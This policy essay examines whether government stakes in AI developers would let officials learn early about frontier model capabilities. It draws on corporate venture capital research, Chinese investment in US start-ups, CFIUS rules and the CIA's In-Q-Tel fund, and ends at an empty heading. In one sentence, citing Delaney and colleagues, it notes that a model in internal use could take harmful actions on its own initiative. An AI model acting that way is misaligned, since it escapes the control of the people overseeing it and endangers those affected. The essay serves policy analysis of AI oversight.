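# Government investment in technology companies as a way of seeing frontier AI progress

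## Why governments have trouble seeing what AI companies build

Governments sometimes buy shares in private technology companies, usually to support an industry or earn a return. But some agencies have bought stakes mainly to learn early what the companies were working on. The best-known case is In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) helped to found in 1999. Such a fund is a strategic investor, one that buys stakes mainly for access to technology or knowledge rather than for profit.

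Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in government shareholding. By July 2026, President Trump had reportedly discussed government stakes in AI firms with people in the industry (Congressional Research Service, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, 2026). OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares (Kalash, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, 2026). Most of the debate over these ideas is about money and who should share in AI's profits. A stake might also let officials see what happens inside a company, which they have reason to want.

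Governments have trouble seeing the capabilities of frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A capability is anything a model can do, whether or not its makers intended it, such as translating a contract or finding an unknown flaw in an operating system and writing a program to exploit it. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that hackers could turn it into a weapon. Officials would like to learn of such a capability well before hackers have it.

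Visibility is what officials know about a company's unreleased technology, which can be far less than they could ask for. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let regulators request a developer's code, data and models. But Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators would already have to know which companies to investigate, and a company that uses a system only internally gives them no sign that the system exists.

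### Who pays for the research

For much of the Cold War this problem was smaller, because the state paid for much of the research. In 1964 the US federal government funded 67 percent of the country's research and development and business funded 31 percent, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a federal statistical agency. Funding the work also gave agencies knowledge of it. An agency that ordered a guidance computer for a missile wrote the specification, read the contractor's progress reports and could send its own engineers to look at the work.

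By 2022 the shares had more than reversed, to 18 percent federal and 75 percent business. The newest estimate, for 2024, is similar. According to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, business funded $592 billion out of $792 billion and the federal government $148 billion, in 2017 dollars. The federal government is still the largest funder of basic research, with 40.6 percent of the total in 2024, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. But this gives it little early warning about frontier AI, because basic research mostly ends in papers that anyone can read, while a frontier model comes out of the later and much more expensive work of building a product.

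In AI, large technology companies far outspend the US government. For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked Congress for $2.8 billion for AI research and development across the agencies in its computing-research programme, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI) expect to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other infrastructure. The two sums are not directly comparable, since one is for research and the other mostly for buildings and equipment, but even 1% of the companies' figure would be nearly three times the federal request.

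Industry has the money to develop AI models and produces most of the notable ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a hand-picked list of notable models and attributes 87 of the 95 from 2025 to industry, one to a university, and five to joint projects between the two. Officials cannot rely on company publications to understand these models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or length of the training run for several of their largest models.

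### The stages of a model's life

A frontier model usually passes through four stages before the public can use it freely. At each stage, a different group of people can find out what it can do.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What outsiders normally learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The engineers who are building it | Almost nothing about what it can do |
| Internal use | The company's staff | Whatever the company chooses to disclose |
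| Selected partners | Chosen customers and testers | Partners learn at first hand; everyone else relies on announcements |
| Public release | Anyone, or any paying customer | Users, researchers, journalists and rivals find things out for themselves |

An AI model acquires its abilities during training, a computation on large amounts of text and other data that sometimes takes more than 100 days. An outsider might notice a new data centre and its electricity use, but neither shows what a model trained there has learned. Even the engineers do not know for certain until they test the model.

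Internal use is a company's use of a model in its own work before any outsider has access. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments or help build the next one. Internal use can begin before training ends. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites Anthropic's documentation to show that the company's staff were using snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the last part of its training.

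This stage varies a good deal in length. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues think the period has generally become shorter, although companies often do not reveal its length.

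Some models may never be released. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear opinion on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, but companies would have a reason to do this, since a model that speeds up a company's own research is worth more if rivals cannot use it. One participant expected companies to keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained on the larger models' output. Anyone who judged such a company by its products would underestimate what it had built.

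Other writers define internal use more broadly. Delaney and colleagues include in-house versions of models already on sale, when those versions have fewer safety filters or greater abilities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model to which a developer gives privileged tasks such as AI research, even if customers can use it too. The narrower definition is the useful one for asking when outsiders first learn of a model. The broader definitions matter because release does not make everything visible. The version that staff use may do things the public version refuses to do.

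At the next stage, a company gives a limited number of outsiders access to the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved, and Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Government testers may also get access around this point, chiefly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reproduces a statement in which Google gives its usual order as internal testing, then trusted outside testers, then a small portion of its users.

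After a company releases a model publicly, customers complain, academics run tests and competitors take the product apart, producing evidence the company doesn't control. Kwon and Casper contrast this with internal use, where outsiders learn only what the company decides to disclose. They also contrast oversight of internal use with oversight of other dangerous industries. The US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site at power plants with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies must send trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Most duties on AI developers begin at release, though a few recent laws apply earlier.

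### What a shareholder may find out

A shareholder owns part of a company and normally has a claim on its profits and a vote in proportion to the shares held. Most of the government stakes under discussion are minority stakes, too small to control the company. Owning shares does not in itself give a right of access to the company's laboratories. A small shareholder in a publicly traded company mostly receives the same published accounts as the public.

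Investors in unlisted companies often negotiate information rights, which are contractual rights to receive accounts, plans or other non-public information. A typical package might contain quarterly and annual accounts and the coming year's budget, sometimes with a right to visit the premises and question managers. The contract determines what the company must hand over, so an investor who wants test results for an unreleased model would have to negotiate a term that covers them.

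A board observer may attend a company's board meetings but not vote. Observers usually receive the same papers as directors, so they can learn a lot despite having no vote. However, companies commonly keep the right to exclude them from discussions of sensitive items, and observers hear only what managers bring to the board. A golden share is a small or special share that gives a government a veto or a board seat. A government can use a veto only on decisions it already knows about.

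### When a warning comes in time

Learning something early is only useful if it is early enough to do something about it. Warning time is the time between a responsible official learning of a dangerous capability and the moment it could first cause harm. Response time is the time the government and others need to prepare a defence once they have the warning. A warning is in time only if

warning time > response time.

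Mythos Preview shows how demanding this is. If Anthropic had told a responsible official everything on the first day of internal use, and attackers could have used the model from the day it was announced, the warning time would have been 42 days. If hospitals and power companies needed 90 days to repair the flaws that such a model can find (an invented but not outlandish figure), they would have finished 48 days too late.

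Both assumptions are too simple, and they err in opposite directions. A company learns what its model can do by testing it, which takes time, so nobody could have given a full warning on the first day. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners instead of putting it on general sale, which delayed attackers' access to it. Restricting a release can therefore lengthen the warning time even if the government learns nothing sooner.

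Delaney and colleagues list ways a model could do damage before its release, while it is still in internal use: an employee could misuse it or steal it, or the model could take harmful actions on its own initiative. A government that first learns of the model at its release gets no warning of these dangers.

Response time also depends on the danger. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days, though the organisations that run the software take longer to install the fix. Developing a vaccine takes months at best, and passing a law may take years. Governments can shorten some of these times by preparing in advance, which for certain dangers may well be cheaper than trying to learn of them sooner.

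### Four questions for any method

Governments can try to see what AI companies are building by buying shares in them, getting briefings, testing models before release, requiring reports by law, or having evaluators or informants inside the companies. The same four questions apply to each method, and a poor answer to any one of them can leave officials without a useful warning.

1. Which companies does the method cover? A stake in one developer reveals nothing directly about its competitors. Stanford HAI's list for 2025 has notable models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and more than a dozen other organisations, and 30 of that year's models came from China, where an American or British official has little hope of buying a seat at the table.

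2. At what stage does it look? A method that begins when a company is ready to sell a model may miss weeks or months of internal use, and it misses altogether any model that the company never sells.

3. Does it reveal capabilities, or only finances and plans? Accounts may show that a company has doubled its spending on chips, which suggests a stronger model is coming but not what it will be able to do. Charnock and colleagues suggest what more useful disclosures would contain, such as test scores for models in internal use and an account of where their abilities differ sharply from those of the public versions.

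4. Does the knowledge reach someone who can act on it and has reason to? An investment manager who hears of a dangerous capability may have no authority to order a defence, or may have promised the company secrecy. The motive matters as much as the authority. Kalash, who is broadly in favour of limited public stakes, warns that a government with shares in an AI developer could lose some of its appetite for investigating the firm or holding it liable for harm.

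## What companies and foreign investors have learned from small stakes

Large companies have long bought minority stakes in start-ups, partly to find out early what smaller firms are inventing. Economists call this practice corporate venture capital, and managers call such an investment a "window on technology". General Motors set up a unit for this purpose in 2010, which has invested in dozens of start-ups in clean-car technology, advanced materials and other car-related fields. Hundreds of companies have made such investments, and their patents are a public record of what they may have learned.

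A patent normally cites the earlier patents it builds on. If an investor's new patents begin to cite a start-up's, the investor's engineers have probably studied the start-up's work. This measure is rough because patent examiners add some of the citations, but most of the research relies on it.

### What investors learned from start-ups

Gary Dushnitsky and Michael Lenox, in *When Do Incumbents Learn from Entrepreneurial Ventures?* (2005), compared large firms that invested in start-ups with firms that did not. The more a firm invested, the more patents it produced, whether or not they gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often, as Dushnitsky explained to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. But a firm needed strong research of its own to benefit. They attributed this to absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise and use outside knowledge, which in practice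 requires staff who already work on similar problems.

One weakness of this kind of correlation is that firms that invest in start-ups may differ from other firms in ways that also affect their patenting. The economist Song Ma found in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* that companies tend to start investing after their own patenting has slumped, so some of the later improvement could be an ordinary recovery.

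Ma's own test, which covers 381 investment units that listed US companies launched between 1980 and 2006, gives stronger evidence. For each real pair of investor and start-up, Ma picked five similar companies that had not invested and five similar start-ups, then combined them with the real pair to make 35 artificial pairs. Ma then checked whether the company in each pair cited the start-up's patents in the five years before and the five years after the investment. Before investing, the real investors cited their start-ups no more often than the comparison companies did. Afterwards the estimated effect was 0.197, which Ma reports as a 19.7 percent increase in the probability of a citation.

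Investors learned from start-ups that failed as well as from those that succeeded, so a stake that loses all its money can still be useful to an investor who wants knowledge. *From Failure to Innovation* (Zhang, 2025) found that failed start-ups held a larger share of their patents in fields where the investor had never patented, and that investors were more likely to cite those patents when the knowledge was new to them.

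Learning from these investments also took effort. Ma found that companies replaced unusually many of their inventors around the time they began investing, and that the new inventors concentrated on absorbing unfamiliar technology. The investment units had a median life of four years, and companies tended to close them once their in-house research had recovered.

None of this proves that a stake gave investors access to secrets. Patents are public, so a company can read a start-up's patents without owning shares in it. The citations show that investors paid attention to the start-ups and used their work, but some investors would have found the same patents without buying a stake. Ma's five-year windows also don't show whether an investor knew about an invention before everyone else did, which is what a government would care about.

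Benson and Ziedonis (2009), in *Corporate Venture Capital as a Window on New Technologies*, examined how 34 corporate investors fared when they bought 242 technology start-ups outright. Those that had invested more in start-ups, relative to their research budgets, made better purchases, though each extra dollar helped less than the one before. The benefit again depended heavily on the buyer's own knowledge. Companies that invested steadily also did better than those that invested on and off.

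In a later paper, *Corporate venture capital and the returns to acquiring portfolio companies*, Benson and Ziedonis (2010) studied 61 leading corporate investors between 1987 and 2003. One in five of the start-ups these investors bought were companies they already held a stake in. Those purchases destroyed value for the buyers' shareholders, although the same buyers did well with start-ups in which they had held no stake. Holding a stake seems to have taught them about a field without making them good judges of the particular company, perhaps because managers grow too attached to start-ups they have backed for years.

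These results mostly come from investments made before 2007, and the practice has changed since. OECD's *What is corporate venture capital and why does it matter?* (2026) covers 240 investment programmes and more than 44,000 start-ups. After a corporate investment, start-ups filed fewer patents than similar start-ups with ordinary venture funding, but their patents received more citations. Patents filed before the investment also received more citations, so part of the effect is the publicity that a well-known investor brings.

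The OECD's researchers also suspect that large digital companies increasingly invest for financial returns. Dushnitsky and Lenox found the largest gains in company value where investors were after technology, so the newer corporate investors may be learning less than the ones Ma studied. However, the Strategic Management Society's *Dumb money or smart money* summarises a pooled analysis of many studies, which found that such investments help the investor's technology advance.

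### The disclosure problem

Before a company invests in a startup, it wants to know whether the startup's invention works. The founder can prove this only by revealing at least part of how it works. But once the company has seen the invention, it may no longer need to pay for it, especially if it has the engineers and factories to copy it. So the founder keeps quiet, the company refuses to invest without that information, and a deal that would have suited both never happens.

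Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, studied 1,646 start-ups that raised money in the 1990s to see whether corporate investors were more or less likely to back start-ups in their own industry. A company in the same industry is usually the best judge of an invention and also the best placed to copy it, so the answer should depend on how well the law protects inventors.

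Where legal protection for inventions was weak, companies were less likely to invest in start-ups whose inventions were aimed at their own industry, and where it was strong, they were more likely to. A founder with a solid patent can show the invention to a rival and sue if the rival copies it. Dushnitsky gave pharmaceuticals as an example of strong protection and information technology as an example of weak protection. In an earlier analysis of 258 start-ups and 74 corporate investors, investment was similarly less likely when the two companies' products could replace each other and more likely when the products complemented each other.

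Another of Dushnitsky's studies, *When do firms undertake R&D by investing in new ventures?* (Dushnitsky and Lenox, 2005), appears to contradict this. It found that companies invest more in start-ups in industries where legal protection is weak. Both results could hold if secrecy makes a stake more valuable and also harder to get. Inventors who cannot rely on patents publish less, and Dushnitsky told Knowledge at Wharton that investing is often the only way to "pierce this veil of secrecy". But founders mostly accept investors they don't see as a threat.

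Frontier AI developers depend heavily on secrecy, so Dushnitsky and Shaver's result suggests they would resist showing unreleased work to a shareholder that builds competing models. A government agency that sells no AI products should meet less resistance. However, founders may have other reasons to be wary of officials, who could delay a release or leak what they learn to a competitor that also works for the government.

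### Chinese investment in American start-ups

In the 2010s the US government worried that foreign investors could learn about American technology through stakes in start-ups. Brown and Singh (2018), in *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, counted Chinese investments in US start-ups for Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Between January 2010 and October 2017, Chinese investors took part in 1,201 financing rounds worth about $31 billion, or 8 percent of the value of all such rounds. Their participation peaked in 2015, at 271 deals worth $11.5 billion, 16 percent of that year's total.

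These figures count all the money in every round that a Chinese investor joined. The Chinese investors' own share was about $3–4 billion in 2015, around 5 percent of the total. This smaller figure better measures how much American start-ups depended on Chinese money, but the larger one may better measure exposure, since an investor who supplies a tenth of a round can receive the same documents as one who supplies half.

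About a third of the deals were at the earliest stage, when a start-up usually has little more than an idea. Brown and Singh took this as a sign that the investors wanted early looks at promising technology. Artificial intelligence accounted for 81 of the financings. They mainly argued that Chinese investors could gain experience with new technology as early as Americans did, and that the US military could lose its technical lead as a result. They also pointed out that the US government did not track venture deals, so they had to take their figures from a commercial database, CB Insights.

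DIUx's study has much more evidence that investors could learn from their stakes than that they did. One of its few detailed cases is Quixey, a Silicon Valley start-up that made technology for searching inside apps. The Chinese company Alibaba was both a large investor in Quixey and one of its most important customers. According to Brown and Singh, Alibaba refused to pay for custom work it had ordered, then used Quixey's shortage of cash to obtain favourable financing terms, which put it in a better position to bid for the technology or the company. Much of Alibaba's power over Quixey came from being a customer. Brown and Singh conceded that they had too few examples to show a standard method.

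In *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows*, Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2024) studied stakes that 344 companies from 32 countries took in US start-ups between 1976 and 2015. They compared each country's patenting in a field of technology after its first investment there with its patenting in a similar field where it had never invested.

After the investment, patent applications from the investing country rose 17 percent relative to the comparison field, and citations of US patents in the field rose 31 percent. The two fields had shown no significant difference in the five years before. The investing companies also increased their citations of the start-ups they had backed. The effects were larger in fields close to basic research and in fields containing patents that the US government had ordered kept secret. *Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues,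 2020), a longer paper on the same data, estimated that Chinese stakes were associated with two to three times as much learning as foreign stakes in general, though the Chinese sample was small and recent.

The researchers describe these findings as correlations. A country that has decided to catch up in robotics will probably invest in robotics start-ups and also hire robotics engineers at home, so its patents would rise even if it learned nothing from the stakes. The researchers found that countries tended to invest in fields where they lagged behind the United States, which fits both a wish to learn and this alternative explanation.

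Skyline Software Systems, a Virginia company whose 3D mapping software the US Army helped to fund, shows how knowledge may move between a company and its investor. In 2013 Skyline took money from a Chinese company, and that year its president attended a developer conference in Beijing on cooperation. The Chinese partner now displays Skyline's technology on its website under a heading about military and national defence. The investment was part of a working partnership, so it is hard to say how much the shares themselves contributed.

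### The rights that concerned Congress

Until 2018 the US government had little power over small foreign stakes. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, could review a deal only if it might give a foreigner control of an American business, which excluded minority investments. Brown and Singh argued that these could transfer technology just as well as deals that gave control.

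Congress closed much of this gap with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which became law on 13 August 2018. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) put it into effect. The new powers apply to businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data about Americans. CFIUS may now review a non-controlling stake in such a business if it gives the foreign investor any of these:

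- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate someone to either;
- involvement in the company's important decisions, other than by voting its shares.

A stake triggers a review because of the rights that come with it. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, technical information in this sense excludes the company's financial information, so an investor who receives only financial accounts does not meet the first test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific clarification for investment funds* gives the example of a foreigner who invests in an American-run fund and sits on its advisory board, where the fund invests in a sensitive US company. If the foreigner has no power over the fund and none of the three rights in the company, CFIUS does not treat the stake as one it may review.

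FIRRMA reflects what lawmakers and regulators believed after looking at the problem, and they may have been wrong. But they had a strong reason to list every route by which a small stake could leak technology, and they left out ownership alone. The patent studies cannot settle whether the lawmakers and regulators were right, because they use lists of investments with little information about the contracts. The studies do show that learning took effort and expertise, which a passive shareholder doesn't contribute.

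The law could also have shown what foreign investors wanted. An investor who cared only about profit could give up the three rights and carry on, while one who wanted technology would have less reason to stay. The evidence is mixed. *Cross-border venture capital, technology flows, and national security*, an early VoxEU article on the research by Akcigit and colleagues, mentions anecdotal reports of a sharp fall in Chinese investment, but the 2023 revision of their paper describes that investment as robust despite the new rules.

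Governments that invest in domestic companies have made different choices about board and information rights. In-Q-Tel often places observers on the boards of its start-ups, while the US government's 2025 stake in Intel came without a board seat or information rights. By the reasoning behind FIRRMA, a foreign investor on the same terms as the Intel deal would have learned very little.

### From start-ups to companies worth hundreds of billions

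Nearly all of this evidence concerns small companies. In Brown and Singh's data, the median Series A round, usually a start-up's first large one, was $8 million. OpenAI raised about 15,000 times as much, $122 billion, in the first quarter of 2026 from investors including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Aranca's *Quarterly Spotlight Corporate Venture Capital Deal Analysis* (2026).

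Frontier AI companies raise so much money that a small investor probably has less bargaining power with them than with a start-up. A founder who needs $8 million may well accept an observer to get it, and start-ups have sometimes taken whatever investor they could find. Akcigit and colleagues describe Kateeva, a maker of display-manufacturing equipment, as an example of companies that turned to Chinese corporate money when American venture funds lost interest. An investor who put $1 billion into OpenAI's round would have supplied less than 1 percent of the money, and OpenAI could have replaced it with one that wanted less information. A government also has leverage through contracts and regulation, but it has that whether or not it owns shares.

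A stake in a start-up may also reveal more than a stake in a large company, because a start-up has fewer projects. A company with 20 employees and one invention will discuss it at most board meetings, while managers at a company with thousands of employees have to summarise many projects for the board. Corporate investors who also supply a developer's chips or data centres may learn more from that work than from their shares, much as Alibaba's position at Quixey came partly from its orders. I expect the findings on working together to apply to large companies better than the findings on stakes.

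Corporate investors wanted to know how an invention worked so that their own engineers could build on it. Officials need simpler information, such as whether a model can break into hospital networks. They can learn this from test results, which a developer can share without revealing how it trained the model.

Investors also need the expertise to understand the technical information they receive. Corporate investors learned most when they had strong research of their own, as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia do in AI. A finance ministry that holds shares normally has no research staff. In the United States and Britain, the people with the right expertise work at CAISI and UK AISI, so a stake would help only if the shareholder could pass technical information on to them.

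Board meetings may also be too infrequent for an observer to hear of a new model before it is announced. Suppose a board meets every 90 days and a developer uses a new model internally for 42 days before announcing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If the meeting dates are unrelated to the model's schedule, the chance that a meeting falls within those 42 days is 42/90, or about 47 percent. Even then, the observer would hear of the model at the meeting only if the managers chose to bring it up. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about six months before release, which would have left time for about two meetings.

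## In-Q-Tel: what the CIA's venture fund told the agencies

The CIA has had something like a corporate investment unit for more than 25 years. In-Q-Tel is a non-profit company, with its own board and staff, that uses money from the CIA and other agencies to look for start-ups whose products those agencies could use. By 2025 it had helped to launch more than 800 companies, according to *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025). Some of those companies are secret, and most of the praise for the fund comes from people who run it, pay for it or have taken its money. But enough is public to work out how In-Q-Tel learns about new technology, and how much of that learning depends on owning shares.

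### Why the CIA wanted a venture fund

During the Cold War the CIA was often ahead of private industry, and sponsored the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes and the Corona satellites. By the late 1990s it could hardly keep up with the information it was collecting, and the software that might have helped was coming from Silicon Valley companies. *In-Q-Tel* (Reinert, 2013) cites the memoir of George Tenet, who became the CIA's director in 1997. Tenet wrote that budget cuts had shrunk the workforce by almost 25 percent and that the internet boom was passing the agency by.

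Small companies mostly avoided doing business with the CIA. Firms that sell to the federal government have to follow long purchasing rules, and a start-up with a dozen employees may have nobody to spare for the paperwork. According to *Government Venture Capital* (Belko, 2004), many small companies also worried about keeping the rights to their inventions.

Ruth David, who ran the CIA's science and technology directorate, proposed handing part of the agency's research to the private sector. A small team spent four months testing the idea on investors, executives and congressional staff, many of whom criticised parts of it, according to the CIA's *In-Q-Tel*, a 2000 article by a member of the team. The team also looked at existing arrangements, such as government-funded research centres and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky military research. It rejected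 them mainly because it thought they could not keep pace with the software business. Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, set up the new company, later named In-Q-Tel, in February 1999.

In-Q-Tel's founders wanted useful products more than warnings about new technology. Under its charter, the fund was to develop new information technology that would solve the hardest problems of the CIA and other intelligence agencies, according to Business Executives for National Security's *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001), a review that Congress had ordered. DARPA's mission, by contrast, includes preventing technological surprise by adversaries. The review also listed "earlier discovery of relevant technologies" among In-Q-Tel's aims, so learning early was part of the plan, but chiefly as a way to find things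 the agencies could use.

### From a list of problems to a trial

The process starts at the In-Q-Tel Interface Center (QIC), the CIA office that links the agency to the fund. In 1999 QIC's staff asked more than 80 CIA offices what they needed, interviewed about 100 specialists and collected about 500 suggestions. They cut these to 30 to 40 and then cut again, partly to keep out anything classified. *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (Molzahn, 2003) lists secure mobile offices, ways of finding information on the web and tools for protecting privacy online among the needs for 2001. The CIA says QIC also manages the relationship with In-Q-Tel and helps get the technology the fund finds accepted inside the agency.

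The list is unclassified, so In-Q-Tel can discuss it with companies whose staff have no security clearance, but the list therefore omits the most sensitive needs. The 2001 reviewers heard from CIA staff who could hardly describe their problems in unclassified terms and doubted they were getting value for money.

In-Q-Tel then looks for companies that might solve the listed problems. Start-ups send it business plans, private investors suggest companies, and its own staff cold-call ones they have read about. When a company looks promising, In-Q-Tel's specialists examine its product and finances in detail. One chief executive told Belko about having "a bunch of PhDs sitting in my office for two or three months".

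A typical deal is worth between $500,000 and $3 million, and only about 15 to 20 percent of it buys shares in the company, according to Reinert. The rest pays for licences and for adapting the product. Mara's *Maximizing the Returns of Government Venture Capital Programs* gives the example of a company whose new antenna is twice the size the CIA needs. In-Q-Tel could pay the company to shrink it. In the early years, only about half of the deals included any shares, Molzahn reports.

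In return for its investment, In-Q-Tel usually gets a board observer with access to all the information about the company's decisions.

Finally, an agency tries the product, usually for 12 to 18 months, and buys it under a separate contract if it works. This has often been the hardest stage. In 2001, anything meant for the CIA's classified network had to go through up to six review boards and 136 procedural steps.

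### Scouting and vetting

In-Q-Tel learns about technology by scouting for companies, vetting the promising ones, and holding a stake in the few it picks. Scouting covers by far the most companies. The figures below come from the 2001 review, Mara, and a presentation by the fund's outside lawyer, *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA* (Smith, 2014).

| Date | Business plans reviewed | Investments | Plans per investment |
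|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2001 | More than 750 | 23 | About 33 |
| About 2009 | More than 7,500 | More than 100 | About 75 |
| Early 2014 | 13,500 | 225 | 60 |

In-Q-Tel now looks into about 1,000 companies a year, its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, told German. It writes up its findings for the intelligence agencies, even on companies it doesn't fund. Bowsher recalled a CIA director of science and technology saying that part of the fund's value was "no surprises". Whenever somebody mentioned a technology that could affect the CIA's work, the director could reply that In-Q-Tel had given a briefing on it six months earlier.

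This is the best public testimony that In-Q-Tel gave officials early knowledge, but it is weak. It comes second-hand from a chief executive who had every reason to repeat it and who named neither the official nor any technology. The six months are In-Q-Tel's lead over the official's other sources, so they don't show how much warning the CIA had. The claim is still plausible, since people who look into 1,000 start-ups a year should hear of many things early.

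The official was praising briefings, and In-Q-Tel can brief the CIA on a company without owning any of it. In its first year, with a budget of about $28 million, In-Q-Tel put much of its effort into a survey that required no shareholdings. The survey covered who was working on what in information technology and how fast the research was moving.

The Pentagon's Defense Venture Catalyst Initiative (DeVenCI) found companies for the military without buying stakes in them. Volunteers from private venture capital firms told it about companies that might meet military needs, and it introduced those companies to officials. By the time Mara wrote in 2011, it had arranged meetings for more than 100 small companies on a smaller budget than In-Q-Tel's.

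However, DeVenCI depended on investors for what it saw. Founders show their plans to people who might fund them, and DeVenCI's volunteers saw those plans because their firms bought stakes. In-Q-Tel's own history also suggests that investing attracts founders. It began by working with established government contractors and asking for bids on specific projects, which put off many smaller firms. Then in September 1999 newspapers described it as the CIA's venture capital firm, and more than 250 small companies sent it ideas. Mara suggests that In-Q-Tel may also have had to buy shares to hear about start-ups from private investors, though this mattered less once the fund was well known.

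A scout therefore probably has to buy shares in some companies to be a plausible investor, but not in every company it learns about. By 2014 In-Q-Tel had invested in one company for every 60 business plans it had read.

Vetting goes much deeper than scouting and also happens before In-Q-Tel buys anything. Companies tolerate the specialists' scrutiny because they want the money, the CIA as a customer and the reputation that comes with passing. Paul Kwan of General Catalyst, a private venture firm that has invested alongside In-Q-Tel, compared the process to an invasive medical exam that is worth it for the "stamp of approval".

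Mara found that most companies welcomed it when government venture funds shared information about them with other agencies, because those agencies were possible customers. Some officials who ran the funds had thought that companies would object.

### What the shares added

In-Q-Tel justifies holding a stake by arguing that investors hear about changes at a company sooner than customers do. According to Reinert, one of its senior directors said in 2004 that mere customers are "often the last to know" when something is going wrong. The director seems to mean ordinary business trouble, such as a supplier running out of money or dropping a product that the CIA relies on. An observer might also hear about a dangerous new product, but neither Mara nor German gives an example of an observer learning something important that the vetting had missed.

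The companies generally valued In-Q-Tel's equity investment less than its other support. Mara received survey replies from 39 companies that the fund had backed. Of those that had sold it equity, about a third called the investment highly or extremely important for developing their technology, while 65.4 percent said this of the money for development work. More than half ranked equity as the least valuable of four benefits, behind the development money, the introductions to government customers and the In-Q-Tel name. And 59 percent thought it very likely that they could have raised enough money without the fund.

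Mara concluded that In-Q-Tel should shift from equity towards paid development. Reinert proposed that it stop buying shares altogether, partly to keep the CIA out of private disputes. In 2006 the government of Ontario investigated whether the CIA could have accessed patients' records through In-Q-Tel's investment in a company whose software Canadian hospitals used. The province cleared the fund, but Reinert thought the next such dispute might end less amicably.

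The survey can't show whether the stakes were useful for learning, because Mara asked companies what they valued and did not ask the CIA what it learned. An observer may be very useful to the fund even if the founder sees no benefit. Some companies also told Mara that In-Q-Tel insisted on buying equity even when the companies weren't particularly interested, so the fund evidently thought the shares were worth having. It may have wanted an observer seat, a share of any profits, or simply to look like other venture investors.

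Agencies could also learn a good deal from trying out a product. In-Q-Tel backed Altaeros, a company that made a self-flying blimp to carry communications antennas. Observers from In-Q-Tel and an unnamed agency watched the blimp rip apart in the air during a flight at an old mining site. The agency suggested that Altaeros buy stronger fabric from one of the military's suppliers, and the next version worked, In-Q-Tel's chief of staff told German. The agency was there as a possible customer, whereas a board observer would probably have learned of the failure from a brief mention in the managers' next report.

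### Who heard what In-Q-Tel had learned

In 2011 Mara reported that what government venture funds such as In-Q-Tel learned from scouting companies mostly stayed inside the funds. Some of the intelligence agencies that paid for In-Q-Tel could suggest investments but had no systematic way to search the companies it had examined. Mara also met many military officials interested in power and energy technology who had never heard of OnPoint Technologies, the Army's venture fund for that field. Mara proposed a shared database with a one-page summary of each company, which might take one extra employee per fund.

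Ten years earlier, the Business Executives for National Security panel had found much the same inside the CIA, where analysts learned more about In-Q-Tel from the press than from their own agency. QIC was putting more effort into overseeing the fund than into introducing it to people who might use the technologies it found. Only a handful of In-Q-Tel's employees had security clearances, so the rest had to rely on QIC to put them in touch with the right people. According to Molzahn, the CIA responded by telling its staff about promising technologies earlier and asking their advice on how to adapt them.

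A delay in circulating a warning would do far more harm than a delay in circulating a useful tool. The official who praised In-Q-Tel for "no surprises" also had little power to act on a danger at an American company. The head of the CIA's science and technology directorate can buy a product or alert other agencies, but the CIA cannot stop a company from releasing software or make a hospital repair its systems. The CIA would have had to pass a warning on to an agency with that kind of authority, and In-Q-Tel's process makes no provision for this.

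### The record

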